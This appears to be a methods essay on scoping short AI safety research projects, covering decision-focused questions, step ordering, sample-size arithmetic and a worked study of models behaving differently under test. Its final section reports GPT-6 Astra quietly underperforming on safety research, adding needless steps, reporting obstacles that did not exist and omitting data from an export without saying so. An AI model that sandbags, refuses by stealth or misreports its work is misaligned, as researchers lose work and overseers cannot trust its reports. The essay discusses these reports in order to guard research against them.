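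The organisations would know which questions were their own, and might exaggerate how much they had used the answers, out of politeness or to justify having asked. Crowley and colleagues avoided this problem by reading bills. Some records in AI safety could serve the same purpose, such as the reports that companies publish with new models, the change history of open-source testing tools, and successive drafts of a code of practice. These records have the same weakness as bills, because a company can cite a study in its report on a model even if the study did not affect the model's release.

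A better check would be to have each organisation write down, before the hackathon, what it would do about each of its eight questions if no new evidence arrived. Someone who didn't know which questions the organisation had asked, or which teams had got calls, could compare these notes with what the organisation had done six months later. If a lab had written that it would keep its current filter, then replaced it after a report favoured a new one, the report probably made a difference. If the lab did what it had planned, the report may have been reassuring, but it didn't change the decision.

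## How to fit a question into a few weeks

A lab that writes down what it will do if no new evidence arrives has also started a research team's planning, because the team can then ask what evidence would change those plans. Most questions reach a team in a much rougher state. "Do models behave differently when they suspect a test?" matters to every organisation that tests AI models, and a research group could spend years on it. *Scoping* means narrowing such a question until the available people, time, money and access can answer it. On a short project the team has to do most of this in the first few days, so it helps to have a procedure:

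1. Name the decision, the person or team who will make it, and the date.
2. Write down which result would change their choice.
3. Find the smallest study that could give that result.
4. Check that the data, computing power and access are available.
5. Start with the likeliest point of failure.
6. Set a date on which to stop, or narrow the question, if that part still doesn't work.
7. Deliver the result in a form the decision-maker can use.

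In an hour or less, a team can write down the decision it wants to inform and the result that would change it. This rules out any question where nobody can name such a result. A team that hasn't named a user for its results can write down its best guess at who that would be and email that person to ask whether the guess is right.

People put off checking access because it is dull, but applying to use an unreleased model or a company's incident records can take longer than the whole project. A team that doesn't already have access should usually pick a study that doesn't need it. Money is often easier to get. SPAR projects, for example, can apply for up to $30,000 for expenses such as computing. According to *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), the proposals that researchers pitch to Anthropic's fellows run to about 700 words each and are sized for one or two people working within the fellowship's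 length and computing budget.

The team should also agree on the form of the result at the start. One way is to draw the final results table on the first day, without the numbers, and show it to the decision-maker. If the decision-maker can't say what they would do with the completed table, the team learns this before collecting any data.

### An hour with the person who asked

Some services in health policy routinely narrow questions so that they can be answered quickly. They produce *rapid reviews*, which are quick summaries of existing research, usually for an official who has to decide something soon. *Performing rapid reviews* (King, Stevens and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual production time as one to four months, about the length of a fellowship. Officials may ask vague questions or expect more than any review could tell them. Reviewers most often meet the deadline by limiting the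 review to fewer questions, treatments or outcomes. A quick first search of the literature helps them see which version of the question existing research can answer.

Most reviewers then define the question by its population, intervention, comparator and outcome. The same four headings work for many experiments on AI. A team would write down which model it will study, what it will change, what it will compare the change with, and which behaviour it will count. If it can't fill in one of the four, it hasn't finished scoping the question.

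Some evidence suggests that talking to the requester helps. In the Sax Institute's Evidence Check program in Australia, an official drafts a proposal for a review, then spends an hour discussing it with a senior researcher, who rewrites it. *Does knowledge brokering improve the quality of rapid review proposals?* (Moore, Redman and colleagues, 2017) compared 60 of these proposals before and after the rewrite. Thirty people who had written such reviews were asked to score the proposals on six questions, using a six-point scale. They didn't know which version they had, and nobody got both versions of the same proposal. They returned 98 of the 120 documents. The rewritten proposals scored higher on all six questions, by about 0.7 to 1.2 points. Clarity about the review's scope improved most, from 3.9 to 5.2.

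The changes in wording were simple. One early draft said only that the review would inform the design of a new model of care. After a session, a proposal might say that the agency would use the review to develop a model for a particular service in hospitals and the community, then seek agreement among clinicians. From this, a reviewer knows that the report has to persuade doctors as well as officials.

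In a follow-up study, *Deconstructing knowledge brokering for commissioned rapid reviews* (2018), Moore, Redman and colleagues sat in on 15 of these sessions, which lasted 66 minutes on average. Each included at least one senior person who could decide the review's content. The researchers running the sessions asked how the agency would use the answer, compared different versions of the question, and worked out which ones the time and budget allowed. Nearly all the officials who answered a survey afterwards said the question had changed, but only 26% answered.

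The trial measured how clear the proposals seemed, and a clear proposal may not lead to a useful review. Part of the improvement may also have come from having a senior researcher do the writing. Moore and colleagues cite another study in which agencies had used 89% of the reviews they commissioned through the program. The figure is encouraging, but it isn't compared with one for reviews commissioned without a session. Rapid reviews also summarise existing research, so they avoid many of the ways an experiment can fail.

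Still, an hour is cheap, and a mentor or organiser could run the session for a short AI safety project. Useful things to ask the decision-maker include:

- What will you do if nobody answers this question?
- When do you have to decide, and who else has to agree?
- What have you already tried or read?
- How large would a difference have to be before you acted on it?
- Would you rather have a report, a dataset or working code?

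The team will probably need to ask more questions later. *Rapid Reviews*, a 2026 tutorial, recommends keeping a small group of people available for quick input. An evaluator could do the same by naming one staff member who will answer a short email within a day. However, *Knowledge user involvement is still uncommon in published rapid reviews* (Nussbaumer-Streit, Ledinger and colleagues, 2025) found that rapid reviews in health often report little input from the people they are for.

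### What to do first

People tend to begin with the part of a project they already know how to do. They make quick progress, but they lose all of it if a later part turns out to be impossible.

Suppose a project has two steps and needs both. One takes 40 hours and has a 90% chance of success. The other takes 10 hours and has a 50% chance. The team learns whether a step has worked only when it finishes that step, and it stops if either one fails. The expected working time is:

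- starting with the risky step: 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 30 hours
- starting with the long step: 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 49 hours

The project has a 45% chance of success whichever step comes first. Starting with the risky step saves 19 hours on average, because half the time the team gives up after 10 hours and can move on to another question.

By the same reasoning, a team with any number of steps should start with the one that has the highest chance of failure per hour of work. Suppose step A takes *a* hours and fails with probability *f*, and step B takes *b* hours and fails with probability *g*. Doing A first takes *a* + (1 − *f*)*b* hours on average, and doing B first takes *b* + (1 − *g*)*a*, so A should go first if *f*/*a* is larger than *g*/*b*. In a longer list, the team can keep swapping neighbouring steps that break this rule until none are left.

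In the example, the risky step has a 5% chance of failure per hour and the long step has a 0.25% chance. Nobody can estimate these chances accurately, but rough guesses are good enough when one is 20 times the other.

A team should start with the step that has the highest chance of failure per hour of work, which isn't always the step most likely to fail. Checking whether a dataset's licence allows the planned use might take two hours and have a 10% chance of ending the project, or 5% per hour. A 60-hour experiment with a 40% chance of failure comes to only about 0.7% per hour, so the team should check the licence first.

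Sometimes the risky step depends on the long one. A team can't test a lie detector on a model's conversations before collecting them, but it can write 20 by hand and try the detector on those. It can also do the difficult part by hand. If the project needs an automatic detector to study something else, a person can label 50 conversations, and the team can check whether the rest of the project works with accurate labels. If it doesn't, the team has no reason to build the detector.

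Pilots like these are worth some extra time. In the two-step example, if a two-hour pilot could reliably show whether the risky step will work, the expected time would fall from 30 hours to 2 + 0.5 × (10 + 40) = 27. This is true even though the project would take two hours longer when the step works.

A failed pilot shows only that one version of the idea didn't work, so the team should find out why before dropping the idea. A mislabelled file is a reason to try again, but if the model never shows the behaviour under any prompt, a better detector won't help.

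### Three people over four weeks

Suppose three people each have 20 hours a week for four weeks (240 hours in total) and want to know whether models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The question matters to evaluators. According to the AI news site Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often in its reasoning than its predecessor did, and Apollo Research concluded that this made its own tests of the model less useful. Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI saw still more signs of this awareness in the next version.

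In this invented example, the team finds an evaluator with a test of how often a coding agent falsely says it has finished a task. The model the evaluator is about to test does this 20% of the time. The evaluator must decide by 29 January whether to spend six weeks rewriting the test to look like ordinary work. It would do so if the rate in realistic conditions were 30% or more.

The team can now narrow the question to one model, one behaviour and two prompt styles. The model is the one the evaluator is about to test. The behaviour is false claims of success, which are easy to check because a program can test whether the code works. One prompt style looks like an exam, with numbered instructions and a mention of scoring, and the other looks like a hurried message from a colleague.

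The evaluator's threshold also determines the size of the study. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% if it is real (the study's *power*), and only a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there isn't one. The standard formula gives the number of trials in each style:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a rise to 40% would take only about 80 trials per style, while detecting a rise to 25% would take nearly 1,100. So it is worth asking the evaluator how large a difference would matter. If the team planned for a five-point difference when the evaluator only needed to detect ten, it would run almost four times as many trials as necessary.

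The 290 trials have to be independent. Running 29 tasks ten times each would also give 290 results, but ten runs of one task tend to give similar results. If the correlation between those runs were 0.3 and each style had its own tasks, the 290 results would carry about as much information as 290 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 78 independent ones. The team therefore writes 290 different tasks and runs each once in each style. Because both styles use the same tasks, neither gets harder ones by luck.

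Even this study gives a fairly rough estimate. If the measured rise is 10 points, the true rise could plausibly be from 3 to 17. The team and the evaluator should agree beforehand what to do with a middling result. They might decide that the evaluator will rewrite the test if the measured rise is at least 7 points, roughly the smallest rise that would be statistically significant in a study of this size.

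| Work | Week | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to the evaluator and write a one-page plan | 1 | 12 |
| Try out the two styles on 40 tasks | 1 | 24 |
| Write the program that runs and scores the trials | 1–2 | 36 |
| Write and check the 290 tasks | 2 | 48 |
| Run the 580 trials and repeat any that crash | 3 | 16 |
| Two people each read the same 150 transcripts to check the scoring | 3 | 28 |
| Analyse the results | 3–4 | 20 |
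| Write two pages and prepare the tasks and code for the evaluator | 4 | 32 |
| Reserve | 4 | 24 |
| Total | | 240 |

The study is most likely to fail because the model doesn't distinguish between the two styles. It would then find no difference in behaviour, and the team could wrongly conclude that suspicion doesn't matter. *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals* includes a way to check this, in which the team tells the model to answer in one language if it thinks it is in a test and in another if it doesn't. With 20 tasks in each style, a model that was guessing would get about 20 of the 40 right, and would get 27 or more right only about 2% of the time. Because the instruction itself makes the model think about tests, a high score would show that the model can tell the styles apart, but not that it would do so without being asked.

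The team can run the same 40 tasks again without the language instruction to see whether the model makes false claims often enough to study. If it makes none in 40 trials, the true rate is probably below about 7%. In that case, the evaluator's figure of 20% doesn't apply to the team's tasks, and the team needs different tasks or a different behaviour.

The team sets the Friday of the first week as its date to drop or narrow the question. If the model can't tell the styles apart by then, the team spends at most two more days rewriting them. If that fails, it switches to a cruder comparison, in which it tells the model in one line of the prompt that the task is a test or that it is real work. The evaluator learns less from this, but it gets an answer before 29 January.

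The study provides no evidence about other models or other kinds of misbehaviour. The two styles also differ in tone and tidiness, so a difference in behaviour might not come from suspicion. The cause hardly matters for the evaluator's decision, because a test that gives misleading results needs rewriting anyway. A researcher who wanted to understand suspicion itself would need a more careful design.

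### The same question in a weekend

Over a weekend, the same three people might have 16 hours each, or 48 in total. That isn't enough time to write 290 tasks or perfect two prompt styles, but they could adapt 80 tasks from a public test and use the cruder one-line comparison. This would produce 160 transcripts, two for each task. At four minutes each, one person could read them all in just under 11 hours, so the team would need an automatic scorer only to check whether the code works.

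With 80 trials per style, the team has an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 40%, but less than a one-in-three chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30%. Finding no difference therefore wouldn't justify leaving the evaluator's test unchanged.

The weekend project can help with a different decision, which is whether to do the four-week study. Telling the model outright gives a rough idea of how much suspicion could matter. If the rate doubles, the longer study looks worthwhile. If it hardly changes, subtle differences in style may well have little effect either, though the model might not have believed the line in the prompt. Hackathon organisers could be the named users of this result if they have to choose which teams to support afterwards.

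Whoever runs the weekend can save the team a lot of time by preparing materials. If the team starts with working code for running a model on a few tasks, it can spend Saturday changing the tasks instead of installing software. A clear report template also helps, because the team can work towards the numbers it has to fill in.

### Whether research plans predict good projects

MATS has its fellows write a research plan early in the program. MATS's *Research Plan* (2024), the instructions for that summer's cohort, estimated this would take five to eight hours. Graders could give up to 20 points for explaining the risk, 40 for the theory of change and 40 for the planned work, including how the timetable would change if something failed. There were no points for naming a person who would use the result or saying which result would change a decision.

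An unsigned May 2026 analysis of MATS data, *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, compares the scores for these plans with how the fellows did later. ("SRP" and "FRP" are different cohorts' names for the plan.) A correlation of 1 would mean the scores put the fellows in the same order as their later results, and 0 would mean the scores were no help in predicting those results.

| Cohort | Fellows compared with mentor ratings | Correlation with mentor ratings | Correlation with having published |
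|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 72 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| 8.0 | 98 | 0.11 | −0.03 |
| 9.0 | 86 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Even the highest correlation, 0.23, accounts for only about 5% of the variation in mentors' ratings. With so few fellows in each cohort, chance could explain both the decline and most of the correlations.

MATS has confirmed some of the background. Rocket and colleagues report that alumni graded the research plans in winter 2023–24, with a median of 76 out of 100, and that mentors rated the fellows separately. The numbers of fellows also fit, with one small discrepancy. Michala, Filan and Kidd (2025), in *MATS 8.0 Research Projects*, count 98 people in cohort 8.0, but the analysis compares plans with publications for 100. MATS (2026) counts 87 people in the next cohort. MATS doesn't seem to have published the correlations under its own name, so they are plausible but unconfirmed.

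If these results are right, a program shouldn't use plan scores to predict who will do well. They are much weaker evidence about whether planning helps, because every fellow wrote a plan and there is nobody to compare them with. The scores also reward a persuasive account of how the work reduces risk, and a fellow could write one and still choose an experiment that takes six months. Neither mentors' ratings nor publications show whether anybody used the result. The analysis recommends keeping the plans because they make fellows think their projects through. That is sensible, but its data can't show that the plans have this effect.

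Part of the trouble may be that experts disagree about what makes a good plan. Baig and colleagues had ten safety researchers score AI-written research proposals. When they scored alone, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely better than chance. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, those who felt strongly confident agreed with other researchers 68% of the time, but agreement over all the judgements was only 49%.

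In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 9%, one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. A team can fix both problems by having someone else read its plan and explain the project back to them. In 23%, the researchers made different predictions, for instance about how well a technique would work in new situations. A pilot might settle that kind of disagreement even if more discussion may not.

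A plan that takes five to eight hours to write uses at most 2% of a ten-week fellowship, so it doesn't have to help much to be worth writing. For the weekend team, eight hours would be a sixth of the project, so it should write a half-page plan and start work.

### When more time means less work

One experienced organiser of AI safety hackathons has found that people given three weeks for a project spend much less time on it than people given a weekend. Someone who signs up for a weekend cancels other plans and works for perhaps 16 hours, while someone with three weeks fits the project around a job and can keep putting it off. At four hours a week, that person would work 12 hours in total. People who can only spare a weekend may also stay away from a longer event because they expect to lose to teams with more free time.

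This is one organiser's impression, without published figures. It depends on what people stand to gain and concerns volunteers competing for prizes, so it is weak evidence about fellows on a full-time stipend. The organiser also thinks one day is too short for an original project, so a shorter deadline isn't always better.

Part-time teams should agree on hours as well as dates. Three volunteers with a month could meet for two full Saturdays and use the evenings in between for reading and emails. Regular deadlines should also help. SPAR, for example, requires written reports throughout its three months. In the four-week example, the check on the two prompt styles is due by the first Friday, because otherwise the team would have no real deadline before the evaluator's.

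### What AI agents change

AI agents can now write most of the code for a short project, which makes some larger studies possible in a few weeks. They speed up some parts of the work more than others, and they can slow down the people who check it.

The best long-term evidence comes from a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and counted the changes they added to the company's code. The count rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing with use. The company reached its target only in the tenth month. Meanwhile, each human reviewer's load doubled, and automated reviews soon covered more of the changes than human reviews did.

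People on a four-week project don't have ten months to learn to use agents. Those who already use agents every day can build their plans around them, but first-time users should probably expect a gain closer to 12% than 100%. He et al. didn't assign AI at random, and the number of code changes is only a rough measure of productivity, so neither figure applies exactly to research.

In the four-week example, agents could write much of the program and draft most of the tasks. If they cut the time for this work from 84 hours to 28, and the team spent 16 extra hours checking the agents' code and tasks, the project would save 40 hours, or a sixth of the budget. Talking with the evaluator and reading transcripts would take as long as before.

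The time the agents save is usually better spent on a second pilot or a clearer report than on studying five models and four behaviours instead of one of each. The agents could easily run all 11,600 trials of the larger study, but one person reading a quarter of the transcripts, at five minutes each, would need about 242 hours, which is more than the whole project has. Another AI model could do the reading, and often should, but the team would still have to check its scoring by hand for each behaviour.

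Agents are also less help in choosing the question. Baig and colleagues tested whether AI models could pick which of two safety proposals experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, while they estimated that human experts would score 77% on the same pairs. The test used only 92 pairs, and newer models may do better. For now, a team can ask an agent for 20 ways to narrow a question, but a person who knows the decision should choose among them.

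Safety projects can also lose time when the AI model they use puts less work into safety research. On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did less work on some tasks when it identified them as safety research, and didn't tell the user. OpenAI's staff had noticed it adding needless preliminary steps, abandoning solutions that worked, and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. One project on sabotage by AI models was stuck for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

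To test this, OpenAI gave Astra pairs of coding tasks with the same technical content. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report, explains that only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation differed. One version presented the task as safety research and the other as research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap between the two.

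Explicit refusals explain little of the gap. When OpenAI excluded them, the gap was still five percentage points. It fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also excluded every case in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. Telling the model to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI thinks excessive caution is the most likely explanation, and it found no sign that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. In Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Nanda objects that an aligned model would just tell the user it didn't want to help.

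A team with four weeks plans to stop if the riskiest step hasn't worked by Friday, but an agent that quietly does less work can make a feasible step look impossible. The risk of abandoning a good project matters more to the team than the agent's motive. Before stopping, the team should have a person or a different company's model spend an hour on the failed step. It can also give the agent a similar task with a known solution. If the agent reports that this task can't be done either, the original failure probably came from the agent rather than the step.

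Agents can also make a project look more successful than it is. In one of OpenAI's examples, a researcher asked GPT-6 Astra to export data that included a grading model's reasoning, but Astra left the reasoning out and decided not to say so. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models were more likely than Astra to omit known obstacles from their reports. The team should therefore count the transcripts itself. If it expects 580 and finds 540, it needs to know which 40 are missing before it reports anything to the evaluator, because an agent that skipped the most suspicious-looking tasks could have removed the difference the team was trying to measure.
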